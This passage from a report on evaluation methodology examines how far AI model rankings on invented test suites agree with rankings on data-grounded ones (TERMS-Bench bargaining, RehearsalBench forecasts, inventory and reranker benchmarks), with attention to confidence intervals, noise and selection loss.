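Comparing many pairs of models can produce false differences, even on shared scenarios. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about three pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to any number of models, using a single test of whether any of them differ.

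### Redrawing the scenarios or the models

A bootstrap estimates how much a result might vary by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data already collected. For the correlation between two suites, the tester can redraw the scenarios, the models or both, and this choice determines what kind of variation the resulting interval measures. Redrawing scenarios estimates how much the correlation would vary for the same models on new scenarios, while redrawing models estimates how much it would vary with other, similar models.

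Deutsch and colleagues tested these intervals on new data. They split both the summarisation programs and the documents into random halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They did this 1,000 times on each of three datasets. An accurate 95% interval should contain that correlation about 95% of the time.

| What the bootstrap redraws | How often the "95%" interval held |
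|---|---|
| Documents only | 58% to 70% |
| Programs only | 76% to 81% |
| Both | 82% to 98% |

These figures are for ordinary (Pearson) correlations between average scores, but the same problem applies to ranks. An interval calculated without accounting for the choice of models is far too narrow to support any claim about models in general.

Adding scenarios does little to make up for having few models. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) scored summarization programs on every available test document, not just those that people had annotated. On two datasets, the interval from redrawing programs narrowed by only 1% and 6%. Redrawing models is also crude when there are few of them, since a bootstrap sample of five models usually contains only three or four different ones.

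The appropriate interval depends on the claim. A firm choosing from a fixed list of models only needs to redraw the scenarios, because it will never deploy a model outside that list. A researcher who claims that invented suites generally preserve rankings is also making a claim about untested models, and should redraw both the scenarios and the models.

### Measures closer to a buyer's decision

Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that both suites put in the same order. Without ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, which is 80% for the five imaginary models. It is easier to interpret than τ. If a buyer uses one suite to choose between two of the five models picked at random, there is an 80% chance that the other suite ranks the same model higher.

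The share of model pairs ordered correctly is also easy to break down by the size of the gap between models. In one of the comparisons by Yauney and colleagues, an algorithm chose ten questions from each of two benchmarks. The ranking from the ten questions had a τ of 0.73 with the full benchmark's ranking in one case and 0.43 in the other. Yet both small tests ordered at least 80% of pairs correctly once the models were six points apart. The two tests were therefore about equally useful for a buyer who doesn't care about smaller gaps.

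Some pairs of models are too close to call on either suite, and counting them as right or wrong gives a false sense of precision. For the road debris images, Zhi and colleagues counted a pair as preserved only if both suites showed a clear difference in the same direction. By this standard, the three pairs that included Gemini were preserved, the other three were unresolved, and none had reversed. Both suites ranked the four models in the same order, but with half the pairs unresolved, this is weaker evidence than it looks.

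Selection loss measures what a buyer gives up by trusting the wrong suite:

selection loss = best score on the target suite − score there of the other suite's winner

If the data-grounded suite is the target, a buyer who relied on the invented suite would lose 3 percentage points by deploying A, which scores 68% on the target, instead of C, which scores 71%. The loss would be the same if D and E had also swapped places, because the buyer would deploy neither. The measured loss tends to be too high because the best score on the target suite is partly luck.

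A better rank correlation does not guarantee a smaller loss. In *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested six methods for predicting which of 43 image-recognition models would do best on a new task. They compared the methods in pairs, checking whether the one with the higher τ over the top five models also picked the better model. In 43% of the comparisons it picked the worse model, which was on average 2.5 percentage points less accurate.

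An imperfect ranking can still lead to a good choice. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) used scores on familiar data to choose among 64 model configurations for unfamiliar data. The average ρ was 0.87, and the chosen configuration was on average less than one percentage point worse than the best.

Judging how much of a ranking is lost also requires a comparison. In another test, Zhi and colleagues ran four object detectors on real drone photographs of traffic and on generated images. Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real images but last on the generated ones. Three of the six pairs of detectors reversed order, so Kendall's τ is 0. The generated images showed rather different scenes, such as water rescues and illegal parking, so artificiality is not the only possible reason for the change.

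A buyer who relied on the generated images would have chosen RF-DETR, which scored 19.1 out of 100 on the real images. Faster R-CNN, the best of the four detectors, scored 20.5. The loss of 1.3 points is more than half of the 2.2-point gap between the best detector and the worst. A buyer who picked one of the four at random would have lost slightly less on average, about 1.2 points.

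## The same negotiating models on invented prices and on Amazon prices

TERMS-Bench is the most direct test of whether the choice of prices changes how models rank at bargaining, because it scores the same models on invented and Amazon prices by the same rule. Zhang and colleagues report a Spearman's ρ of 0.90 between the two rankings, with Claude Opus 4.6 first in both. The figure is correct, but it comes from only eleven models, some practically tied and one far behind the rest.

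### Thirteen models on invented prices

Each model completed the 1,800 invented negotiations once, at its highest reasoning setting if it had one. A deal was possible in 1,200 of them. In those, surplus efficiency ranged from 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.189 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that Zhang and colleagues included as a reference point. The other eleven models scored between 0.522 and 0.686, with margins of error of about ±0.015.

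Every model except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time when one was possible, so the order of the top twelve depends almost entirely on the prices they negotiated. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9%, but finished twelfth because it kept only 52% of the zone. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 kept the largest share in the deals it made, 72%, but missed about one deal in twenty and came second.

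GPT-4o-mini reached a deal only 52% of the time. In a typical failure, it opened at 90 as a seller, would not lower its price, and walked away after one counter-offer from a buyer who could have paid 51.6. A fixed rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer scored 0.387, about twice GPT-4o-mini's score.

Another variant, also with invented prices, had the models make 192 purchases for resale. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, or 71% of the available profit, while the best fixed rule earned $48,776. GPT-4o-mini missed out on 80% of the available profit.

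### Eleven of them on Amazon prices

For the Amazon run, Zhang and colleagues kept the counterpart's rules and the metrics but left out two models, GPT-5.4 and Doubao, which had ranked eleventh and twelfth on invented prices. They say they chose models with a comparable run on invented prices, but these two also had one. The omission probably matters little, because ρ would have been 0.88 if both had scored the same on Amazon prices as on invented ones, and 0.94 if both had finished just above GPT-4o-mini.

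The number of negotiations per model is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report 100 per regime, which would make 300 per model, but they also report 1,643 for Claude Opus 4.6. The margins of error, about ±0.02, fit the larger number better. The figure of 100 probably refers to each combination of regime and counterpart family.

An asterisk in the table marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

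| Model | Maker | Invented prices | Rank | Amazon prices | Rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.694 | 1 | 0.710 | 1 | +0.016 |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 0.686 | 2 | 0.625 | 5 | −0.060* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.660 | 3 | 0.681 | 2 | +0.021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 0.640 | 4 | 0.649 | 4 | +0.009 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.639 | 5 | 0.671 | 3 | +0.032* |
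| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 0.618 | 6 | 0.613 | 7 | −0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.606 | 7 | 0.618 | 6 | +0.012 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.604 | 8 | 0.492 | 10 | −0.112* |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 0.601 | 9 | 0.562 | 8 | −0.038* |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 0.597 | 10 | 0.498 | 9 | −0.099* |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 0.189 | 11 | 0.086 | 11 | −0.103* |

The same seven models fill the top seven places on both suites. Seven of the 55 model pairs swapped order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.75. Five of those swaps are among the top seven models and two are among the bottom four.

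Zhang and colleagues conclude that models in the upper half tend to gain on Amazon prices and models in the lower half tend to lose. They suggest that strong models make good use of the product's reference price, while weak ones do badly with the much wider price range. The evidence for the losses is stronger than for the gains. Five models gained, but only Gemini's gain is clearly more than noise, whereas Qwen, Kimi and GPT-4o-mini each lost about ten points. A safer conclusion is that most of the strong models scored about the same on Amazon prices and most of the weak ones scored lower. The main exception is GLM 5.1, a strong model that lost six points.

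Using Amazon prices therefore mainly widened the gaps between models. The average score fell by only three points, but the gap between first and tenth place grew from 10 points to 22. A rank correlation can miss this completely. GPT-5.5 beat Qwen by only 0.2 points on invented prices, which is almost no help in choosing between them, and by 12.6 on Amazon prices. The pair still counts as unchanged because GPT-5.5 was ahead both times.

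A buyer who wanted the best model regardless of cost would have lost nothing by relying on the invented suite. But the two Claude models were also the most expensive to run, and a buyer who ruled them out on cost would have picked GLM 5.1. On Amazon prices, GLM 5.1 scored 0.625 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.671, a selection loss of 4.6 points.

### How much 0.90 can support

The squared changes in rank are 9 for GLM 5.1, 4 each for Gemini and Qwen, and 1 each for five other models. They add up to 22, so:

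ρ = 1 − 6 × 22 / (11 × 120) = 0.90

The approximate 95% interval for the rank correlation runs from 0.57 to 0.98. If these eleven models are a sample of the models someone might want to test, the data are consistent with anything from a loose resemblance between the two rankings to a nearly identical order. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but that only rules out unrelated rankings, which were unlikely to begin with.

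Including GPT-4o-mini also inflates the correlations. It finished last by a wide margin on both suites, so its ten pairings with the other models were practically certain to agree. Without it, ρ is 0.87, τ is 0.69, and the interval for ρ widens to about 0.42 to 0.98.

Near-ties have the opposite effect, since they produce swaps that mean very little. On invented prices, Gemma scored 0.640 and Gemini 0.639, while GPT-5.5, Qwen, Grok and Kimi all scored between 0.597 and 0.606. Zhang and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, but their margins of error allow a rough estimate of the noise. If the errors of different models are independent, two runs of the invented suite on fresh scenarios would order about four of the 55 model pairs differently. Switching to Amazon prices swapped seven pairs, so more than half of those swaps could be noise.

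By the same margins, only two pairs of models swapped order with a clear difference on both suites. GLM 5.1 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on invented prices and behind both on Amazon prices. Without GLM 5.1, ρ would be 0.94, so most of the evidence that the ranking really changed comes from that model.

GLM 5.1's bargaining style might explain its fall. It opens with extreme prices and concedes slowly. On invented prices, it lost about 10% of the possible deals this way as the seller and none as the buyer. This style could lose more deals when the zone is a tiny part of the price range. But Zhang and colleagues put both Claude models in the same stylistic group, and those did well on Amazon prices, so the style can't be the whole explanation.

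### Losses from tone and from hidden traits

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models' weaknesses carry over from one suite to the other. They did this by comparing four of the six counterpart families, which differ in two ways:

| | Tone reveals the counterpart's stance | Tone is always neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts weakly to the model's offers | Candid | Taciturn |
| Reacts strongly to the model's offers | Expressive | Strategic |

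The cue penalty compares the two columns:

cue penalty = average score against candid and expressive − average score against taciturn and strategic

On invented prices, this figure was negative for all thirteen models, from −0.009 for GPT-5.4 to −0.072 for GPT-5.5, even though an informative tone should help a model and so make the figure positive. Zhang and colleagues attribute the negative values to friendly messages, which lead models to concede too much, and pressuring messages, which make their play brittle.

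They checked this by removing the counterpart's messages for three models, in negotiations where a deal was possible. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.670 to 0.706, Grok's from 0.588 to 0.630 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.188 to 0.216, although only Grok's rise is clearly larger than the noise. None of the three did worse without the messages, which supports the idea that the messages were a distraction.

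The inference penalty compares the two rows:

inference penalty = average score against candid and taciturn − average score against expressive and strategic

Ten of the thirteen models did worse against candid and taciturn counterparts. These counterparts behave mostly according to their hidden limit, urgency and stance, so a model that infers these should do well against them.

The cue penalty was smaller on Amazon prices than on invented prices for all eleven models, by a median of 0.040, while the inference penalty was larger for ten of the eleven, by a median of 0.045. For example, GPT-5.5's cue penalty went from −0.072 to −0.004, and Gemma's inference penalty went from −0.013 to −0.076. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reference price gives a model a more reliable guide than the counterpart's tone, while the wide price range makes misjudging the counterpart's hidden traits more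 damaging.

They test the shifts across the eleven models and get p-values of 0.001 and 0.002. These probably overstate the certainty, because all the models bargained in the same scenarios. If the scenarios with candid counterparts happened to be slightly harder in one suite, every model's penalty would move in the same direction. The evidence for any single model is weak, since each shift is clearly different from zero for only two of the eleven.

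The inference penalty may also be larger because almost any sensible buyer counts as rigid on Amazon prices. Expressive and strategic counterparts respond more strongly to rigidity, so the gap between the rows could change even if the models bargained the same way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each model's weaknesses come from the model, not the invented prices. Their figures support this better for the group than for individual models. The two suites' rankings of the eleven models by cue penalty correlate only weakly (ρ about 0.2), and the rankings by inference penalty correlate about as weakly. Kimi had one of the smaller cue penalties on invented prices and the largest on Amazon prices. Such a low correlation is not surprising, since the penalties are small compared with their margins of error, but it means that a penalty measured on one suite poorly predicts which models will have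 the largest penalties on the other.

Models almost never agreed to impossible deals on either set of prices. None of the eleven models tested on Amazon prices ever did, nor did twelve of the thirteen tested on invented prices, and Qwen made a single mistake in 600 negotiations. Zhang and colleagues also report that models recognise impossible deals more easily on Amazon prices, but they compare the Amazon result with a different measure on invented prices, how often a model itself called off an impossible negotiation, which ranged from 6% to 100%. A model can avoid a bad deal without recognising that no deal is possible, by holding firm until the counterpart leaves.

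### The hardest fifth of the invented suite

The ranking changed more within the invented suite than between invented and Amazon prices. Zhang and colleagues scored each negotiation's difficulty from its starting conditions. Where a deal was possible, half of the score came from how narrow the zone of possible agreement was relative to the price range, and the rest came from the counterpart's stance and the time pressure on the model. They sorted the negotiations by score into five equal groups and ranked all thirteen models within each group.

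In the four easier groups, the order was close to the overall one, with ρ between 0.92 and 0.96. In the hardest group it was only 0.62:

| Model | Overall rank | Rank in the hardest fifth | Score in the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 12 | 7 | 0.41 |
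| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 9 | 0.40 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the overall leader, scored 0.78 in the easiest fifth and 0.45 in the hardest. GLM 5.1 fell further, from 0.79 to 0.40. Gemini fell the least of any model, from 0.71 to 0.51, and ranked first in the hardest fifth.

Some of this reshuffling is noise. Even if the hardest fifth had its full share of the negotiations where a deal was possible, it would have only 240 per model, which gives a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. It probably had fewer. Claude Opus 4.6's scores in the five groups average 0.65, well below its overall 0.694, so the harder groups must count for less in the overall figure. The top five models are only six points apart, so their exact order means little. GLM 5.1's fall from second to ninth is harder to attribute to chance.

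Comparing 0.62 with 0.90 is also slightly unfair, because the first figure covers thirteen models and the second covers eleven. For the eleven models in both comparisons, the order in the hardest fifth correlates more strongly with the order on Amazon prices (ρ = 0.80) than with the overall order on invented prices (ρ = 0.58).

Six of the eleven models change rank in both comparisons, each in the same direction both times. GLM 5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen fall, while Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Grok rise. With so few models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the Amazon negotiations are difficult in the same way as the hardest invented ones, only less so. Someone with only the invented suite could have learned something about the Amazon ranking from the hardest fifth of that suite, including that GLM 5.1 might not stay in second place.

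### Why much narrower zones did less damage

The difficulty score rates a negotiation as harder when its zone is narrower relative to the price range. Only a quarter of the invented zones are narrower than 17% of the range, while half of the Amazon zones are narrower than 1.3% of theirs. If this measure were right, nearly every Amazon negotiation would be harder than the hardest invented ones, yet the models' average score fell by only three points.

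Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the reference price. A model that starts near it is already in or close to the zone and can then try for a better deal, whereas a model that searched the whole range would rarely hit a zone that narrow.

Since the two sides' shares add up to one, a model that played both roles equally often and always closed at the reference price would have a surplus efficiency of about 0.50. Kimi and Qwen did no better than this on Amazon prices, scoring 0.498 and 0.492, though that doesn't prove they settled at the reference price. The top four models scored between 0.649 and 0.710, well above this baseline.

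This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it directly. One way to test it would be to rerun the Amazon scenarios with the reference price and price history hidden. If the ranking then looked more like the one in the hardest fifth, the visible price would be the likely cause. If it stayed the same, the counterpart's unchanged rules would be a more likely cause.

The hardest fifth also differs from the Amazon suite in ways unrelated to a reference price. Its negotiations tend to combine narrow zones, time pressure and aggressive counterparts, while the Amazon suite keeps the ordinary mix of counterparts. The Amazon ranking is also based on several times as many negotiations where a deal was possible, so it is less affected by chance. We therefore can't tell from the two correlations how much of the difference comes from the visible price.

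### Models from spring 2026

These results are for models that were current in spring 2026 or earlier, most of which their makers have since replaced. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, which ranks models on programming tasks, now lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7. Zhang and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for TERMS-Bench, where they treat the ranking on invented prices as official and the Amazon run as a robustness check. No TERMS-Bench ranking of the newer models appears to be available.

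The ρ of 0.90 may not hold for newer models. If they are all strong enough to use the reference price well, the large gaps between the top seven and bottom four models on Amazon prices could disappear. Those gaps account for much of the agreement between the rankings, since ρ was only 0.71 among the top seven alone.

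## Other comparisons that use business records

Besides Amazon's price histories, researchers have compared bank call logs, retail sales and shoppers' searches with invented tests. In most of these comparisons the leading models stay near the top, but agreement between the rankings ranges from nearly perfect to weak, and some of the nearly perfect agreement is based on very little data.

### Forecasts for fictional banks and real organisations

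For RehearsalBench, Siddiqui and Perera modelled 14 fictional banks on real call records and had language models forecast what happens when the banks' call centres change how they work. Each simulated caller hangs up if the wait exceeds their patience. The program measures the effect of a change by running the same 200 sequences of calls with and without it.

Every model forecasts the same list of changes, including two fewer staff, an AI voice agent and two hours of coaching a month. For each one it predicts the effect on five outcomes, such as the average wait, and gives an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true effect four times out of five. Before adjusting for the different scales of the outcomes, the score for an interval is:

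interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the interval misses the effect

Lower scores are better. Suppose extra evening staff cut the average wait by 8 seconds. A model that forecasts a cut of 5 to 15 seconds scores 10, the width of its interval. A model that forecasts 9 to 11 seconds misses the actual cut by 1 second and scores 2 + 10 × 1 = 12. Both intervals are centred on 10 seconds, but the wider one scores better. The ranking therefore depends on how well a model estimates its uncertainty as well as the size of the effect.

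Siddiqui and Perera ranked 12 models on these forecasts about fictional banks, and again on forecasts of 33 changes that real organisations had made. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was 0.92. The top five models were the same in both rankings, as were the bottom three, and most models moved by no more than one place. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved furthest, from second on the fictional banks to fifth on the real changes. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had almost the same score.

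They also checked how often other rankings put a pair of models in the same order as the real changes did:

| Ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Forecasts for the fictional banks | 89% |
| Price per output token | 67% |
| LMArena leaderboard | 60% |

LMArena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers. Its rankings did little better than a coin toss at predicting which of two models would forecast organisational changes better. A simulation of the forecasting task was a better guide than LMArena's votes, which come from real people but concern a different task. Siddiqui and Perera added the LMArena comparison after the fact, and it covers only 55 of the 66 model pairs because the leaderboard omits one model.

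### Disguising the real changes

The real changes had already happened, so a model's training data might have included their outcomes. Sixteen of them involved open-source software teams adopting AI coding tools, nine involved government contact centres, six were randomised workplace trials, and two came from a US bank.

Siddiqui and Perera began with 38 candidates. At least one model flagged the source of 37 of them, and only ten passed the first screen. In those ten, they had replaced names, swapped identifiers for codes, and shifted dates by whole years while keeping the weekdays the same. They disguised the rest more heavily and readmitted 23. These versions gave only a general type of organisation, counted time from the date of the change, and explained how a tool worked without naming it.

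They also multiplied the counts from each source by a hidden factor between 0.5 and 2, and the durations by another between 0.7 and 1.4. A centre where 800 of 10,000 callers hung up might appear as one where 1,120 of 14,000 did. The rate is still 8%, but a model can't look up the totals.

A model may recognise an organisation without knowing what happened there, so Siddiqui and Perera also asked each model directly about the outcomes. They included placebo questions about changes that never took place, some of them at the same organisation two or three years earlier or later. They then excluded 29 combinations of a model and a change, about 7% of the total, because the model seemed to know the outcome. Most of these involved published trials. In a stricter test, they dropped every change whose source a model had identified, and ρ fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Recognition therefore doesn't explain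 most of the agreement, although a model could still have benefited from a vague memory that neither check revealed.

### Why 0.92 may be too high

Resampling the real changes, with the 12 models and their ranking on the fictional banks held fixed, gives a 95% interval for ρ of 0.50 to 0.92. The rough formula based on the number of models gives 0.67 to 0.98. Neither interval covers the uncertainty from both the sample of changes and the sample of models.

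The result also depends heavily on the two of the 33 changes that come from the US bank. Without them, ρ is 0.73. They are among the real changes most like the simulated ones, and Siddiqui and Perera also used that bank's records to check the simulator.

The real changes barely separate the models. A test for differences between the models' scores on them gave p = 0.07, which met Siddiqui and Perera's own threshold of 0.2 but not the usual 0.05. They don't report a noise ceiling, but this result suggests that a second set of 33 changes might rank the same models rather differently. The correlation of 0.92 with this ranking is therefore probably partly luck.

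Some of the agreement may also reflect how confident the models are rather than how well they understand organisations. The share of outcomes inside a model's intervals was strongly correlated between the fictional banks and the real changes (ρ = 0.78). Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often gave intervals that contained only 11% to 50% of the simulated effects. A model this overconfident will lose points on almost any forecasting test, regardless of subject.

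The models predicted that an AI voice agent would raise repeat calls by about half a percentage point, compared with 0.10 points in the simulator. Siddiqui and Perera count this as a fivefold overestimate, but the simulator's figure is an assumption.

It is also unclear how much the call records contributed to the agreement. Almost half of the real changes concerned software teams, which have little in common with a bank's call centre. If models that forecast well for the bank also forecast well for software teams, the benchmark may be measuring a general skill. A simulator with invented call volumes might measure that skill just as well, but nobody has compared the two.

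The agreement does not extend to the models' advice either. RehearsalBench also has each model choose a plan for the bank. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 forecast about equally well, but GPT-6 Luna's plans saved only 0.7% of costs, while Claude Haiku 5.5's saved 5% to 7%. Siddiqui and Perera did not test whether the ranking by plans holds for real organisations.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Afterflow, the company that publishes the benchmark, keeps the simulator, the scoring code, the fictional banks and the descriptions of the real changes private so that future models can't train on them. It has released the results for each model. One of the two researchers works for Afterflow. The researchers fixed most of their criteria for agreement before running the models, but they settled on the final 33 changes four days later, when they already knew the ranking on the fictional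 banks.

### Real sales with invented costs and deliveries

Stock control allows a more direct comparison, because a program can replace invented demand with recorded sales without changing the rest of the task. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 720 invented cases and 600 based on the 2019 sales of 200 H&M fashion products. In each case, the model decides how much to order in every period, earning a margin on each sale and paying to store leftover stock. Its score is its profit as a share of what it would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

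The H&M cases add real dates and product descriptions, but the costs and delivery times are still invented. Baek and colleagues also chose products that sold in at least 50 weeks of the year at a steady price, which leaves out much of what makes fashion hard to stock.

They compared three ways of using a model with a standard ordering formula. The model could work alone, adjust the formula's suggested order, or supply forecasts for the formula to use. These are the scores of the two strongest models when deliveries kept to a fixed schedule:

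| Who decides the order | Invented demand | H&M sales |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.677 | 0.486 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast alone | 0.578 | 0.431 |
| Gemini, adjusting the formula's order | 0.689 | 0.525 |
| Grok, adjusting the formula's order | 0.698 | 0.492 |
| Formula, with Gemini's forecasts | 0.709 | 0.537 |
| Formula, with Grok's forecasts | 0.707 | 0.539 |

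All the scores fell sharply on the H&M sales, by 0.15 to 0.21 in most cases, but the ranking of the seven methods changed only through three swaps between neighbours. Two of these swaps were between Gemini and Grok. When the two models adjusted the formula's order, Grok led by 0.009 on invented demand and Gemini led by 0.033 on H&M sales. When they supplied forecasts, the lead was 0.002 on both datasets. These differences are so small that most or all of the swaps could be noise.

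The remaining swap is more informative. Gemini alone did clearly worse than the formula on invented demand but just as well on H&M sales. Baek and colleagues say the models used their knowledge of products and seasons, such as when people buy swimwear, while the formula ignores descriptions and dates. The visible reference price in TERMS-Bench may have similarly helped strong models by giving them something familiar to reason from.

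Gemini's loss to the formula on invented demand also depends on which patterns Baek and colleagues chose. Gemini beat the formula on three of the ten patterns, which were gradual rises, gradual falls and sudden drops. A suite with more trends and fewer random fluctuations could have put Gemini first without any real data.

### Thirty-three retail forecasts

A comparison can also produce identical rankings because it is too small to detect a difference. In *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested six models on 520 supply-chain tasks. They invented 487 of the tasks and based the other 33 on sales data from the M5 Competition, a public contest in retail forecasting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored about 0.03 lower on the M5 tasks, but they ranked in the same order. The gap between the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the worst, DeepSeek R1, was 0.230 on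 the M5 tasks and 0.227 on the invented ones.

All 33 M5 tasks are about forecasting demand, whereas the invented tasks also cover delivery routes, stock levels, supplier risk and other problems. The two sets therefore differ in the kind of task as well as the source of the data. Comparing the M5 tasks with only the 59 invented forecasting tasks would have better isolated the effect of the data source.

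Thirty-three tasks are also too few to rank models with similar scores reliably. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.528 overall and Llama 4 Scout 0.521. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference over 33 tasks is 0.035, five times the gap. The two models would then swap places about 40% of the time even if using real data made no difference. The identical order is therefore partly luck. Yu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, calling the result reassuring but saying that 33 cases from one category can't rule out bias in how they built the test.

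Two language models, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, graded the answers, and the top two models in the ranking are both Claude models. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain their lead, because they also came first on Qwen's grades alone and on the 182 tasks with a checkable answer. Lower in the ranking, DeepSeek R1 rose two places on Qwen's grades, so replacing the judges changed the order more than replacing the data did.

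Yu and colleagues also ran five models on IndustryOR, a set of 100 real optimisation problems with known answers. Only the two Llama models, Scout and Llama 3.3 70B, appear in both tests. They scored about the same on the main test, with Scout slightly behind, but on IndustryOR Scout solved 38% of the problems and Llama 3.3 70B solved 25%.

### Shoppers' searches and a hand-written rule

Online shops use rerankers, models that sort the products a search engine has found. Many are built on language models, though they don't hold conversations. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, compared ten rerankers on the benchmark ShopRank-Bench. In each test case, the reranker is given a search and two products from a real catalogue, and has to rank the better one higher.

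The main track uses searches from a commercial shopping engine's logs, and a panel of three language models decided which product was better. In the hand-constructed track, a language model rewrote the searches, and a fixed order of priorities determines which product is better. For example, when someone is looking for a brown watch under $30, price matters more than colour, so a purple watch at $25 beats a brown one at $45.

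| Reranker | Shop searches | Rank | Hand-constructed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooWork 8B | 83.4% | 1 | 54.3% | 1 |
| ZooWork 4B | 81.2% | 2 | 47.5% | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2% | 3= | 27.5% | 6 |
| Jina-m0 | 79.2% | 3= | 29.9% | 4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.5% | 5 | 27.8% | 5 |
| ZooWork 0.6B | 76.6% | 6 | 31.7% | 3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.5% | 7 | 25.4% | 8 |
| BGE-v2-m3 | 73.3% | 8 | 24.4% | 9 |
| BGE-large | 71.6% | 9 | 23.3% | 10 |
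| BM25 (word matching) | 56.2% | 10 | 26.7% | 7 |

The two rankings correlate at ρ = 0.83. The top two rerankers are the same, but the smallest ZooWork model rises from sixth to third and Qwen3 8B falls from joint third to sixth. When Xue and colleagues kept the shop searches and products but rewrote the product data as prose, the new ranking correlated with the original at ρ = 0.96, so the change of format altered the order less than the hand-constructed track did.

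Random guessing would score 50%, but nine of the ten rerankers scored lower on the hand-constructed track, meaning they usually preferred the product that the rule counts as worse. Xue and colleagues think the rule is wrong, because a model trained to follow it agreed with the language-model judges on only 38.8% of a separate set of pairs. The rerankers still ranked in roughly their usual order on this test, even though its answers are doubtful. A high rank correlation between an invented suite and a data-grounded one therefore doesn't show that the invented suite's answers are right.

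A third track tests whether rerankers keep to a stated budget. The 4B ZooWork model beat the 8B model on this track, 88.6% to 85.0%, because the 8B model favoured cheaper products too strongly, even when both options were within budget. A shop that cared most about budgets would choose a different model from one that followed the main ranking.

The main track has real searches and products but no record of what shoppers chose. All three judges picked the same product in only 1,843 of the 10,511 pairs, and 4,223 pairs each depend on one judge's decision. The ZooWork team also built the benchmark, and two of the three judges supplied the labels used to train the team's rerankers. This probably helped those rerankers on the main track.

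### Requests from real users

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* compared ten models on 20 work activities. For each activity, it used 50 real requests from public chat logs and 50 that GPT-5-mini wrote while playing a worker. Its ρ of 0.67 is an average over 20 small, noisy comparisons, so it is not directly comparable to RehearsalBench's 0.92, which comes from combining all cases into one ranking.

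Noise may not be the whole explanation, however. The average ρ was 0.86 between two sets of activities that were both tested with invented requests. The models' order therefore changed less between these sets than it did when real users' requests replaced invented ones for the same work. This suggests that the source of the requests itself matters. Real requests may also produce noisier rankings, partly because the sorting of chat logs by activity was only about 91% accurate, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

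Results on the invented requests agreed equally well with results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from experienced workers in 44 occupations (average ρ again 0.67). The invented requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's tasks cost an estimated $500,000 or more. They are a useful approximation for a firm that can't afford tasks like GDPval's, but they are not reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

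Invented and human-written questions can also produce very different model rankings. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) used both kinds to rank up to five models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and one of the question sets was about sales. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was often low and sometimes negative. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) provides material for a similar test at a single company, the website builder Wix: 200 real customer questions, 200 simulated ones drawn from customer conversations, and 6,221 that a language model wrote from the company's help pages.

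## When a language model writes the test questions

The most common kind of synthetic test suite is a set of questions written by a language model. Researchers who compare these questions with ones people wrote for the same purpose usually find the generated ones easier. The effect on model rankings depends largely on whether they are easier for every model or mainly for some.

### Valid but easier

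In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo recreate two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation. In one example, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. The same question is repeated with three edited versions of the passage, including one in which the guitar burns too. DROP tests arithmetic on facts in a passage, such as the difference between two auction prices.

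When a model was prompted with the instructions for CondaQA's human writers, at most a quarter of its questions were valid. Gill and colleagues therefore split the work into small steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and a series of automatic checks picked the first acceptable one. In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions followed the original guidelines. The researchers removed invalid questions before testing any models.

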